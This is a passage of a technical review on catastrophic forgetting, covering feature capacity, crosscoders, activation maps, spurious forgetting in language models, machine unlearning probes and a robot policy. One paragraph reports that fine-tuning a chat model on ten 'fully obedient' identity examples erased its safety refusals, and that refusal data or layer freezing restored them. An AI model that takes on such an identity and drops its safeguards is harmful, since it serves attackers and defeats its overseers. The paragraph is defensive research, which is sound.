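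Forgetting was worse in deeper networks. Each feature vector in a deep network depends on all the layers below, so a change in any of them can weaken it. When layers were added to the encoder, shared features lost nearly all their capacity. Some forgetting appeared even between tasks with no features in common, apparently because the vectors had changed length.

### Strength and overlap under replay

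These experiments used no replay, but Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026) included it in a similar artificial setting in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*. A fixed random network turned 50 known features into signals, which a trainable encoder compressed to as few as five activations. Each task used its own set of features.

They measured each feature by switching it on alone and recording the encoder's output. Its representation strength R is the length of that output. Its superposition strength S is the sum of the squared lengths that the other features' outputs have along its direction. These two numbers contain the allocated capacity, since substituting them into the formula gives

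C = R² / (R² + S)

For feature 1 in the last row of the table, R is 0.5 and S is 0.36, which gives 0.25 / 0.61 = 0.41 again.

Rarer features overlapped more, but they also tended to have stronger representations, and more overlap didn't always mean more forgetting. The features that lost the most strength were both weak and heavily overlapped, and so had the lowest capacity. Strong features stayed strong even when they shared their directions with many others. Features were most vulnerable to forgetting soon after they first appeared.

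Overlap dipped sharply at each switch to a new task and then grew past its earlier level. Checkpoints saved only at the end of each task would not show the dip, much as they do not show the stability gap in accuracy.

The evidence for the role of strength is only suggestive. Wasilewski and colleagues fitted an equation that predicts the change in R from R, S and the time since the feature appeared. Repeated fits selected different terms, although the signs of the main ones were stable. They also did not connect R to accuracy, and a feature can lose strength without making the network less accurate.

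### Tracking features in a Vision Transformer

In a real network, the features are unknown and have to come from a dictionary. Features are hard to follow when a separate autoencoder is trained on each checkpoint, because dictionaries that start from different random weights learn partly different features. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) gives this as the reason to fit one dictionary to all checkpoints at once. A crosscoder does this by combining the activations of all the checkpoints for an input into one shared list of feature scores, then rebuilding each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own set of vectors. Feature 131, for example, is then the same feature throughout, and its vector can turn, grow or shrink between checkpoints.

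Masip and colleagues used a crosscoder on a small Vision Transformer, an image network that processes a picture as patches. The network learned CIFAR-10 in five tasks of two classes, each with its own readout. The first task was dogs and trucks, and the second was cats and cars. The crosscoder had 192 features for 128 activations and kept six active per input. For each task, the researchers followed the five features that best predicted the label and that the readout relied on most.

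Accuracy on old tasks fell. The feature vectors grew while the network learned a task and shrank afterwards, but their directions did not overlap much more than before. The exception was that the first task's vectors grew after the second task, probably because both tasks separate animals from vehicles.

The researchers then tested whether misalignment caused the forgetting. They built a new readout for each old task from the later feature vectors, weighting each vector by its feature's original importance. This restored accuracy on the first task but helped only marginally on the others, so they concluded that fading was the main cause.

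If every feature shrank by half and nothing else changed, the rebuilt readout's scores would also halve and the predicted class would stay the same, so uniform shrinkage alone would not explain the readout's failure. The failure suggests that the old features had become weak compared with the rest of the activations, or that five crosscoder vectors missed part of what the network had used. A linear probe on the same activations would help distinguish these explanations.

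The crosscoder's training can also make a feature appear to fade when it hasn't. Its loss includes an L1 penalty on the length of every feature vector at every checkpoint. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared a language model before and after chat training and showed that this penalty can shrink a vector to zero in one model even though the feature is present in both. The penalty can also lead the crosscoder to represent one model's copy of a feature through a different combination of vectors. In their experiment, an L1-trained crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, and most of these showed one problem or the other. A crosscoder that instead keeps only the strongest features in each batch largely avoided both problems.

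Minder and colleagues also offer a way to check whether a feature is really absent from one of two models. They take the feature's vector from the model where it is strong and find the multiple of it that best explains the other model's activations. A multiple near zero is evidence that the feature is absent. To measure forgetting, the check would also have to allow for rotation, since a feature that had only rotated would give a low value too.

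The penalty in the Vision Transformer study was small, and its effect is unknown. The study used no weight decay, so weight decay cannot explain the fading.

In two earlier layers, features gained capacity and length as tasks accumulated. This contrasts with Ramasesh and colleagues' finding that layers near the input barely change, though the experiment is small. One feature for flat ground had faded from the last layer by the fifth task, while a similar feature in a middle layer had become important for recognising aeroplanes and ships. Several of the first task's most important features responded to backgrounds such as asphalt and grass, so some of what the network forgot was a shortcut for telling dogs from trucks.

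When all tasks shared one readout, feature vectors shrank less and their overlap increased more. The theory gives a reason to expect extra pressure pushing features away from the old classes' readouts, since every new image has a target of zero for those classes. With the usual classification loss, this push is strong only when the network gives an old class a substantial probability for a new image.

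### Translating later activations back

*Lost or Hidden?*, by Filus, Corizzo and colleagues, asks how many of an old task's features are still accessible, without following how each one moves. The procedure has five steps:

1. Save a checkpoint just after the old task, and train a sparse autoencoder on its activations for that task's training images.
2. Run the same images through a later checkpoint, and fit a linear map (a matrix and a constant) that turns the later activations back into the earlier ones.
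3. Encode the old task's test images with the same autoencoder three times, using the earlier activations, the later ones as they are, and the later ones after the map.
4. Count a feature as active if its score exceeds its own average on at least 5 percent of the images.
5. For features that stop being active, train a classifier on the later activations to predict which images originally activated them.

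A feature that stays active is called retained, and one that doesn't is called seemingly deleted. A seemingly deleted feature is recovered if it becomes active again after the map is applied. If it doesn't, it is decodable if the classifier can predict it at all, and lost if the classifier can't.

The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, split into two tasks of five classes, and on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes. They used 40 of the Tiny ImageNet classes in two tasks of 20, and all 200 in ten tasks of 20. They compared four training methods. The table gives the network's accuracy on the first CIFAR-10 task and how well the classifiers could predict that task's seemingly deleted features.

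| Method | Accuracy just after the task | Accuracy after the second task | Predicting seemingly deleted features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 93.3% | 66.9% | Worse |
| Dark Experience Replay++ | 93.4% | 85.6% | Worse |
| Learning without Forgetting | 91.4% | 90.8% | Better |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 72.3% | 46.1% | Better |

The methods rank differently by accuracy than by how well they preserve features. The replay method kept most of its accuracy but lost the fine structure of its features, while elastic weight consolidation lost 26 points of accuracy, as much as plain fine-tuning, but kept its features more readable. The comparison is a little unfair to both because elastic weight consolidation started with different and weaker features. It has no old task to protect during the first task, so its 72.3 percent accuracy there must come from other training settings.

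Plain fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation had the most features that seemed deleted. The linear map recovered many of the seemingly deleted features, including almost all of those for Learning without Forgetting on the two-task Tiny ImageNet sequence. Replacing the map with a small nonlinear network recovered one to three more features in two cases and did no better in the others.

More of each old task's features became inactive as training continued over ten tasks. The map recovered somewhat less under plain fine-tuning, elastic weight consolidation and the replay method as tasks accumulated. Under Learning without Forgetting, it recovered almost as much at the end as at the beginning, so this method seems to keep the drift close to linear.

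Similar drift occurs in language models. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compared two checkpoints of Pythia-70m, a small model, from early and late in one training run. A reconstruction fitted to one checkpoint's activations had an explained variance of 0.91. On the other checkpoint, its explained variance was −0.86, which is worse than predicting the average. A fitted rotation raised this to 0.73.

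### How much the categories depend on their thresholds

Filus and colleagues found no lost features, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because they counted a feature as lost only if the classifier's F1 score was exactly zero. F1 combines precision, the share of the classifier's positive answers that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. If a feature is active on 5 percent of images, a classifier that labels every image positive has a precision of 0.05 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.10. The feature would therefore count as decodable even if the classifier had no information about it.

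The category covers a wide range of scores in Filus and colleagues' examples. After plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, one feature for birds had an F1 of 0.44 and a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on active and inactive images) of 0.88. If the classifier made mistakes at the same rate on both kinds of image, about seven in ten of its positive answers would be wrong. Another feature had an F1 of 0.28. Filus and colleagues accept that very low scores may amount to loss in practice. The distribution of scores is more informative than the category counts.

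The activity rule can also miss fading. Suppose a feature scores 1 on 10 percent of images and 0 on the rest, so its average is 0.1. Its score on those 10 percent could fall to 0.2 and the feature would still count as retained, provided the autoencoder still selected it.

The results were stable when the researchers varied the threshold from 0.6 to 20 percent of images and changed the autoencoder's sparsity and batch size. But they ran most of these checks on Learning without Forgetting with the two-task Tiny ImageNet sequence, which produced little forgetting, so the checks give limited evidence that the method measures forgetting correctly. The autoencoders also explained just over 60 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 40 percent of what the network represented may lie outside all five categories.

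### What a successful translation establishes

Like the Procrustes alignment of whole representations, the linear map needs the old task's images and their activations at the earlier checkpoint.

A good fit also does not prove that the network remembered anything. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* (Smith, Mannering and Marcu, 2025) used model stitching, which joins parts of different networks with fitted maps. It successfully stitched image classifiers to networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data, and to clustered random noise. Filus and colleagues' map faces a stricter test because it has to reproduce the old activations, not just the right answers. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) recommends this kind of direct matching as a compromise between comparing the shapes of representations and comparing performance.

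Even so, a linear map may be able to rebuild the old features from those the network learned in later tasks. For example, a fur feature learned from cats in a later task could restore the score of one learned earlier from dogs. Hess and colleagues found this effect with linear probes.

None of the three forgetting studies includes an exclusion network. Adding one would just require fitting the same map from its activations to the old checkpoint's, encoding the result, and counting the features that become active. Only the recovered features beyond that number are evidence of memory. Some features may date from earlier training, so a feature's history should begin at the checkpoint before the task, just as relative forgetting needs a score from before the task.

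In a follow-up study, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Induce Local Geometry for Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Faber, Filus and Pawela (2026) test the features differently, by protecting them. After each task, they train an autoencoder on stored images. For each image, they find the directions in which a small change in the activations would most change the feature scores, and they penalize movement along these directions during later training. On ten CIFAR-100 tasks with a shared readout and a pretrained Vision Transformer, accuracy reached 76.0 percent, 12.2 points above the best established method they tried.

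The penalty worked well only in combination with replay and the constraints from all earlier tasks. Without either, accuracy was 27.6 percent. The constraints also take up extra memory that the competing methods did not have. The main experiments used dictionaries smaller than the representation, and these performed about as well as larger ones, so the gain doesn't depend on the autoencoder separating the activations into individual concepts.

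### Whether a dictionary is needed

Recent work questions the reason for using dictionaries. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seem to mix unrelated things, and that in an early image network the mixing came mostly from faults in the architecture. Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job when positive and negative activations are counted separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of the cases they sampled.

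If this holds for continually trained networks, an experimenter could follow the neurons themselves. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) compared each neuron of fine-tuned language models with the same neuron before fine-tuning, and found that fine-tuning reused functions from pretraining. This comparison needs no dictionary or penalty on vector lengths, and it needs no matching between checkpoints because each neuron keeps its place in the network. Like M-PHATE's maps of hidden units, it would mislead if later training rotated or reordered the activations.

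## Applying the measures to language models, robot policies and unlearning

Most of the networks in the earlier experiments classify images, and many have a separate readout for each task. A language model uses a single readout for all tasks, which scores every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary. Translating a sentence and answering a history question therefore use the same output weights, so an experimenter has no separate readout for the old task to refit.

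Class labels are often missing too, since no list of classes describes an ability such as writing French. Researchers therefore use matched inputs, which are pairs that differ in one controlled way, such as two phrasings with the same meaning. They compare the activations or predictions that the model produces for each input.

### A grammar with deleted rules

Luo, Lee, Saxe and Sclocchi made such pairs from an artificial grammar in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, a November 2026 study. Each sequence starts from one of 24 symbols. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules do the same to each new symbol, and after four rounds the sequence has 16 tokens. The model receives only these tokens. At each level, every symbol has six alternative pairs, which are synonyms because they can replace the same symbol. No pair belongs to two symbols,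 so each valid sequence has exactly one tree of rules. The grammar allows 24 × 6¹⁵ sequences, or about 11 trillion.

The researchers trained a small transformer, the standard language-model architecture, to predict the next token in these sequences. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol at every level and continued training on the reduced grammar, which still allows about 344 million sequences. This fine-tuning contains nothing new and no penalty for using the deleted rules, so the model only has to stop producing half of the pairs it learned.

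They followed the change with three main tests:

1. **Generation.** The model writes its own sequences. The researchers work out the tree behind each one and count how often it uses a deleted rule. In the full grammar, the share is 50 percent.
2. **Representation.** They take a sequence that follows the kept rules, replace one pair with a deleted synonym, and compare the model's activations for the two versions at the point where it predicts the last token.
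3. **Prediction in context.** The earlier part of the sequence uses deleted rules, but the last token and all the symbols above it in the tree follow kept ones. The model can predict the last token well only if it still interprets the deleted rules correctly.

The representation test uses the score

q = average over pairs of [h(x) · h(x′)] / d

where h(x) and h(x′) are the activations for the original and altered sequences, and d is the number of activations, here 512. The researchers first rescale each activation to mean 0 and variance 1 over the original sequences, so q is 1 if the replacement changes nothing. For comparison, they also replace the symbol with a different one, which should change the prediction. If q falls to the level of that comparison, the model treats a deleted synonym like an unrelated symbol.

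Fine-tuning quickly brought the share of deleted rules from 50 percent to almost zero. But q stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, and during that time the model could still predict the last token after a context full of deleted rules. Both q and this ability eventually deteriorated at about the same time.

Another experiment shows the intermediate state more directly. The researchers gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence from the old grammar, with deleted rules in it, and let it write the rest. The model used kept rules almost entirely, and in most cases its second half fitted the first, which required it to identify the symbol that the first half stood for. Much later in fine-tuning, the second half often no longer fitted, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules.

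The model also stopped producing deleted rules level by level, from the bottom of the tree to the top. The time this took for each level was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of pairs kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. For k = 3, this gives relative times of about 1.7, 3, 5.2 and 9 for the four levels.

The researchers attribute this to how much fine-tuning has to change each probability. At the bottom level, a token might have had six possible neighbours with probability 1/6 each. After the deletion, three have probability 1/3 and three have probability 0, so each changes by 1/6. Rules higher up affect a token through many routes whose effects average out, so the probabilities change less and the gradient is weaker.

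This argument strictly holds only for the bottom level. In a linear approximation of the model, the upper levels changed more slowly during training than in the real model. The researchers do not explain why.

### Why the representations deteriorate later

The learning rate gives the main evidence about the cause of the slow change. The researchers used Adam, an optimiser that scales its updates so that each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η at every step, whatever the size of the gradient. If the updates keep the same sign, a weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the signs vary at random, most of the movement cancels and the typical distance is η√t. The number of steps needed to move a distance D is therefore

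D / η under a steady push, and (D / η)² under random updates.

With η = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, this gives 100 steps for the steady push and 10,000 for the random updates.

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change three times faster and a random drift nine times faster. The researchers compared rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The three curves for the use of deleted rules coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the learning rate. The curves for q, and for a linear probe fitted on kept rules and tested on deleted ones, coincided when plotted against the number of steps times the square of the learning rate.

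A smaller learning rate should therefore widen the gap between the two kinds of forgetting. At a tenth of the rate, the output would take ten times as many steps to change and the representation a hundred times as many.

In a further test, the researchers changed the loss to ignore any token already about 3,000 times less probable than the most probable one, so that training stopped pushing against deleted rules once they were suppressed. The share of deleted rules then stopped falling at a small value, but the representations deteriorated on the same schedule as before. Continued suppression of the deleted rules therefore can't be what damages the representations.

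Pulling the weights gently back towards their pretrained values did not affect the fast change in output, but it delayed the loss of the representations and, when strong enough, prevented it throughout the run. Weight decay could make this loss happen earlier, which is consistent with Masip and colleagues' theory of feature vectors.

Together, these tests make random drift a convincing explanation for the grammar. They also mean that a representation may look intact at one checkpoint and be gone after a hundred times as many steps.

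The relearning results were less clear-cut. The researchers retrained checkpoints on the full grammar and counted the steps until the model again used deleted rules at close to the original rate. Checkpoints that had been fine-tuned for longer needed more steps, even while the linear probe's accuracy was still near 100 percent. Their output had become more strongly biased against the deleted rules, and retraining had to undo this bias.

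For the three upper levels, the model still relearned the rules much faster than a new network learned them, until the representations deteriorated. For the bottom level, relearning was slower than learning from scratch at every checkpoint, because a new network learns these simple rules in very few steps. This comparison used one training run.

### A bilingual model that stops writing French

In a more natural example from the same study, the researchers trained a model with about 34 million weights on web documents in which each sentence appeared at random in English or French. They used machine translation to produce the missing versions. They then fine-tuned the model on English alone.

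The model's French output dropped rapidly, long before 100 steps. To test the representation, the researchers paired each sentence with a copy in which all words except the first and last were shuffled. A model that understands a language should represent the two differently, so rising similarity here indicates forgetting. The similarity for French rose only after about 100 steps. The model's ability to predict the start of an English sentence after a French passage also outlasted its French output.

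In a control, the researchers replaced the passage before a sentence with unrelated sentences in the same language. Up to about step 100, a relevant French passage improved the model's predictions as much as a relevant English one. By the end of fine-tuning, the French passage hardly helped.

The speed of relearning changed at about the same point. After 100 steps of English, a model trained again on both languages recovered its French almost immediately. After 1,000 steps or more, it needed almost as much training as a model that had only learned English. That English-only model serves as an exclusion network, and its general language skills let it learn French faster than a network with random weights.

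The result was similar when the researchers kept French and removed English, when they used Turkish instead of French, and when they trained without weight decay. But the evidence is weaker than for the grammar. The researchers did only one fine-tuning run for each case, and the shuffled sentences test sensitivity to word order, which is only part of understanding a language. The interval between the two kinds of forgetting is also much shorter than in the grammar. The researchers compared learning rates only for the grammar, so random drift is a plausible but unconfirmed cause of the French loss.

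The result held only partly in larger, existing models. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for writing code, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They rewrote about 835,000 Python files so that all used the same indentation, or the same way of inserting values into text, without otherwise changing the programs. They report a similar separation between output and representation "in limited cases", so their conclusion that this separation is general in natural-language fine-tuning is too strong for now.

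### Losing the answer format but keeping the facts

Fine-tuning on a narrower version of the old data is a mild form of continual learning, because the model has nothing new to store. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, added new facts as well. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work, and trained a model from scratch in three stages:

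1. In pretraining, the model learned from short biographies of the first 100,000 people.
2. In Task 0, it learned to answer questions about people from this group, such as "What is the birth date of Curtis Chase Emley?". The facts were already familiar, so it mainly had to learn the question-and-answer format. (The main text has it train on all 100,000 people, while the appendix has it train on 50,000.)
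3. In Task 1, it learned to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 new people.

Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100 to around 10 percent within the first 150 steps of Task 1. At the end of the 62,500 steps, it was 11.2 percent.

To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues retrained each checkpoint on half of the Task 0 questions for one pass and tested it on the other half. The retraining can't supply the answers to the other half, because one person's university can't be inferred from another's. Guessing would rarely work, with 300 universities and 67,200 possible birthdays. Accuracy on the other half returned to nearly 100 percent for checkpoints from the first 150 steps, and to 96 percent for the final one.

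A linear probe may draw on features from other tasks, but the model can answer a held-out question only if its weights still contain the relevant fact. The result is strong evidence that the model lost very few facts.

Zheng and colleagues call the effect spurious forgetting. They attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", meaning the ability to apply stored knowledge to a task, not agreement with human values. The idea predates their paper, though they present themselves as the first to identify it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting* credits Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan's *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), among others, with showing that much of what a model seems to forget may be recoverable.

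To explain the drop, Zheng and colleagues compared the directions in which the weights moved at different stages. The first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same space as Task 0 had, and during those steps, lowering the loss on Task 1 raised the loss on Task 0. The researchers conclude that these steps undo what the model learned in Task 0 about answering questions. Later steps moved the weights in a very different space, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input. The resulting shifts in the activations seemed to start in those layers and grow towards the output.

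They therefore tried freezing the bottom layers during Task 1. The table compares this with other methods. Where they tried several settings for a method, the table gives the best result among the settings that kept accuracy on the new questions above 99 percent.

| Method | Accuracy on old questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2% | 99.9% |
| Projecting out the update that undoes Task 0 | 13.3% | 99.9% |
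| Elastic weight consolidation | 13.5% | 99.9% |
| Replay of old questions that the model generates itself | 18.9% | 99.9% |
| Subtracting part of the early weight changes | 22.6% | 99.4% |
| Freezing the bottom seven layers and stopping early | 44.2% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 20% of the real old data | 76.9% | 99.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the real old data | 80.6% | 99.9% |

Freezing worked best among the methods that store no old data, but it closed only about two fifths of the gap between plain fine-tuning and the 96 percent reached by retraining. Replay closed more than three quarters of that gap. Even with replay, the model lost its Task 0 behaviour and then regained it while learning Task 1, much like the stability gap in image classifiers.

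Zheng and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for freezing. If each layer's weights change by a small amount at right angles to what the layer already does, the upper bound on the total shift in the output grows with the number of layers that change, so freezing layers reduces it. They treat the model as a stack of linear layers, and a smaller bound doesn't guarantee less forgetting.

The role of the bottom layers differs from what Ramasesh and colleagues found in image networks, where layers near the input barely changed. The two findings may still be compatible, because freezing layers during training, unlike resetting them afterwards, also changes what the remaining layers learn.

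The timing of the loss fits the fast process in the grammar fairly well. Using Adam with weight decay, Zheng and colleagues observed forgetting after about 200 steps at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, 600 at 10⁻⁶ and 1,000 at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Scaling from the first figure, the last two would be 1,000 and 2,000 if the delay were inversely proportional to the learning rate, and 5,000 and 20,000 if it were inversely proportional to its square. The measured delays grow more slowly than either, so they don't suggest random drift.

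The effect depends on the size of the new task. With only 20 or 200 new people per task, the model forgot little to begin with.

Zheng and colleagues found similar patterns in existing models. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat for ten passes on ten examples that gave it a new, fully obedient identity. Its safety score, 100 percent minus the rate of successful attacks, fell from 100 percent to 0. Another ten passes on ten harmful requests paired with refusals brought the score back to about 99 percent. This case is harder to interpret than the biographies, because ten refusals might teach a model to refuse even if it had never learned to before.

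Freezing six layers during the harmful fine-tuning cut the rate of successful attacks from 99.8 to 1.2 percent. But freezing six layers made models worse at tasks that required storing new facts. In a sequence of edits to a model's knowledge, it lowered the success rate of the edits from 62.5 to 51.5 percent, while freezing one layer after the first task raised it to 70.9 percent. The right number of frozen layers therefore depends on how much the model still has to learn.

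### Unlearning and the retrained network

Machine unlearning has the opposite goal from continual learning. It aims to remove the influence of particular training data, for example because someone has asked a company to delete their records. Any information that survives is a failure, and testing only the model's output can miss it.

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) tested seven methods for unlearning one of the ten classes in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. They then fitted a linear probe to all ten classes, including the removed one.

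| Network | Own accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on the removed class | Probe accuracy on the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 98.7% | 98.2% | 98.1% |
| Retrained without the class | 0% | 45.1% | 98.3% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.0% | 98.1% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.2% | 97.4% |
| POUR-D | 0.02% | 70.2% | 96.5% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.7% | 97.5% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.4% | 98.1% |
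| Boundary Shrink | 13.6% | 49.4% | 85.2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.2% | 23.9% |

Four methods brought the network's own accuracy on the removed class to zero or almost zero, but a probe still recognised 70 to 83 percent of that class's examples. POUR-P had the highest probe score, although it is one of the two methods designed to work on the representation. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR came closer to the retrained network on the removed class, but they also reduced performance on the other nine classes.

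The retrained network starts from the same initial weights as the original and trains only on the remaining data. It serves as the exclusion network here, and unlearning aims to reproduce it with less computation. Its probe score on the removed class is 45.1 percent, far above the 10 percent expected from guessing. The initial weights were pretrained on CIFAR-100, which probably raised the score. A researcher who used 10 percent as the target would judge even perfect unlearning a failure.

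The original network is also a poor reference. SSD and POUR-D kept 47 percent of its advantage over the retrained network (25.1 of 53.1 points), even though their score of 70.2 percent looks like substantial forgetting next to the original's 98.2. Amnesiac kept 56 percent of the advantage, POUR-P 72 percent, and SCRUB only 2 percent.

Retraining with a different random seed gives a somewhat different network, so Yong and colleagues trained ten networks this way and measured how much they varied. On images of the removed class, the CKA between pairs of retrained networks was typically between 0.78 and 0.84. The network produced by SCRUB had an average CKA of only 0.52 with the retrained ones, so Yong and colleagues don't consider it fully consistent with retraining.

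That doesn't show that SCRUB left behind information about the class. They prove that two networks can give identical answers and still have different representations, and the toy network shows why. Its old readout doesn't use the second coordinate, so adding the same number to that coordinate for every class A point changes the representation but none of the answers. The difference may be unrelated to the removed class.

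Yong and colleagues also tried to restore the class by training on five images of it, and counted the epochs until accuracy on its test images reached 90 percent. Seven of the ten retrained networks reached that level, in 44 to 48 epochs. SSD's networks needed 25 to 35 epochs and POUR-D's needed 15 to 16, although one of the three POUR-D runs failed. The SSD and POUR-D networks also kept far more of their accuracy on the other classes, about 77 to 83 percent compared with 36 to 58 percent for the retrained networks. These results agree with the probe scores.

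The two remaining results show why relearning speed needs a second measure. SCRUB's networks reached the target in 4 or 5 epochs, but their accuracy on the other nine classes was then 0 percent, so they had probably started giving the same answer to every image. Amnesiac's networks never reached the target in three runs, although a linear probe scored 74.7 percent. The probe had found information that retraining on five images, within the chosen training budget, did not turn back into correct answers.

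The study covers only the removal of whole classes from image classifiers. Training ten reference networks took less than an hour on one GPU, but retraining a large language model for each deletion request would take far too much compute. If the unwanted data came from a later fine-tuning stage, an auditor could create a reference by repeating only that stage from the earlier checkpoint, without the unwanted data. No reference for pretraining data can be produced with as little compute.

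### A robot policy that keeps its tasks only in familiar conditions

In continual learning, a network's output can also look better than it should. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough*, Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026) studied Pi0, a robot policy, which is a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Pi0 combines a pretrained image-and-language model with a module that produces actions. They trained it on four sets of ten simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. While it learned each new task, half of every batch came from a replay store with 1,000 frames per earlier task.

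They tested every task after each stage of training, both in the familiar setting and under seven kinds of change, including different lighting, a moved camera, a new starting position for the robot and a reworded instruction. The table gives the success rate just after learning a task and the average drop during later training, both averaged over the ten tasks. The figures for changed conditions are also averaged over the seven kinds of change.

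| Task set | Familiar, just after learning | Later drop, in points | Changed, just after learning | Later drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 79% | 2.6 | 52% | 40 |
| Object | 91% | −0.5 | 64% | 48 |
| Goal | 72% | −1.7 | 47% | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | 56% | −3.6 | 18% | 16 |

In familiar conditions, the policy forgot almost nothing and improved slightly on three of the four sets. In changed conditions, it lost at least three quarters of its initial success, often after only one or two more tasks. The absolute drop was smallest on LIBERO-10 only because the policy started with little success there, and it still lost about nine tenths of that.

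Replay probably explains the difference, since the stored frames all come from the familiar setting. Training on them preserves the policy's behaviour in those scenes but doesn't directly train it to keep working in others.

The activations of two robot policies are harder to compare than those of two image classifiers, because a policy's movements determine what its camera records next and two checkpoints soon receive different images. Ruiz and colleagues therefore recorded one set of trajectories and fed the same frames to both checkpoints. Activations drifted more in changed conditions than in familiar ones. The difference was slight in the vision component, small but consistent after the combined image-and-language stage, and largest in the action module. Its size is uncertain, however, because the recordings for familiar and changed conditions came from different checkpoints.

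They then fitted linear probes that predicted the position of the object to be moved, in three ways:

- A probe trained and tested on familiar scenes generally did best.
- A probe trained on familiar scenes and tested on changed ones did worst in 92.9 percent of the combinations of checkpoint and task. Its median R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, was −1.32 on the image-and-language activations and −3.33 on the action module's.
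- A probe trained and tested on changed scenes recovered in most cases, though usually not to the level of the first.

The results were similar for the position of the robot's gripper, with the transferred probe doing worst in 96.6 percent of cases. Gripper position is a weaker test, because the policy receives the robot's own position as an input.

Ruiz and colleagues conclude that the activations still contain the information in unfamiliar conditions, but in a form that a readout fitted to familiar conditions can't decode. This resembles readout misalignment, except that the mismatch is between familiar and unfamiliar scenes at the same checkpoint instead of between two checkpoints.

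The probes are weaker evidence about why performance collapsed later. In at least a tenth of the combinations, the policy had only just learned the task, while only 3.4 or 7.1 percent of combinations were exceptions. The transferred probe must therefore have done worst for many newly learned tasks too, when the policy still often succeeded in changed conditions. The mismatch could explain the later collapse only if it grew during training or the policy became more sensitive to it.

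The study covers one model and one replay strategy, with a single training run, and its analysis of the activations is correlational. Adding frames from varied conditions to the replay store would directly test whether the narrow store causes the collapse.
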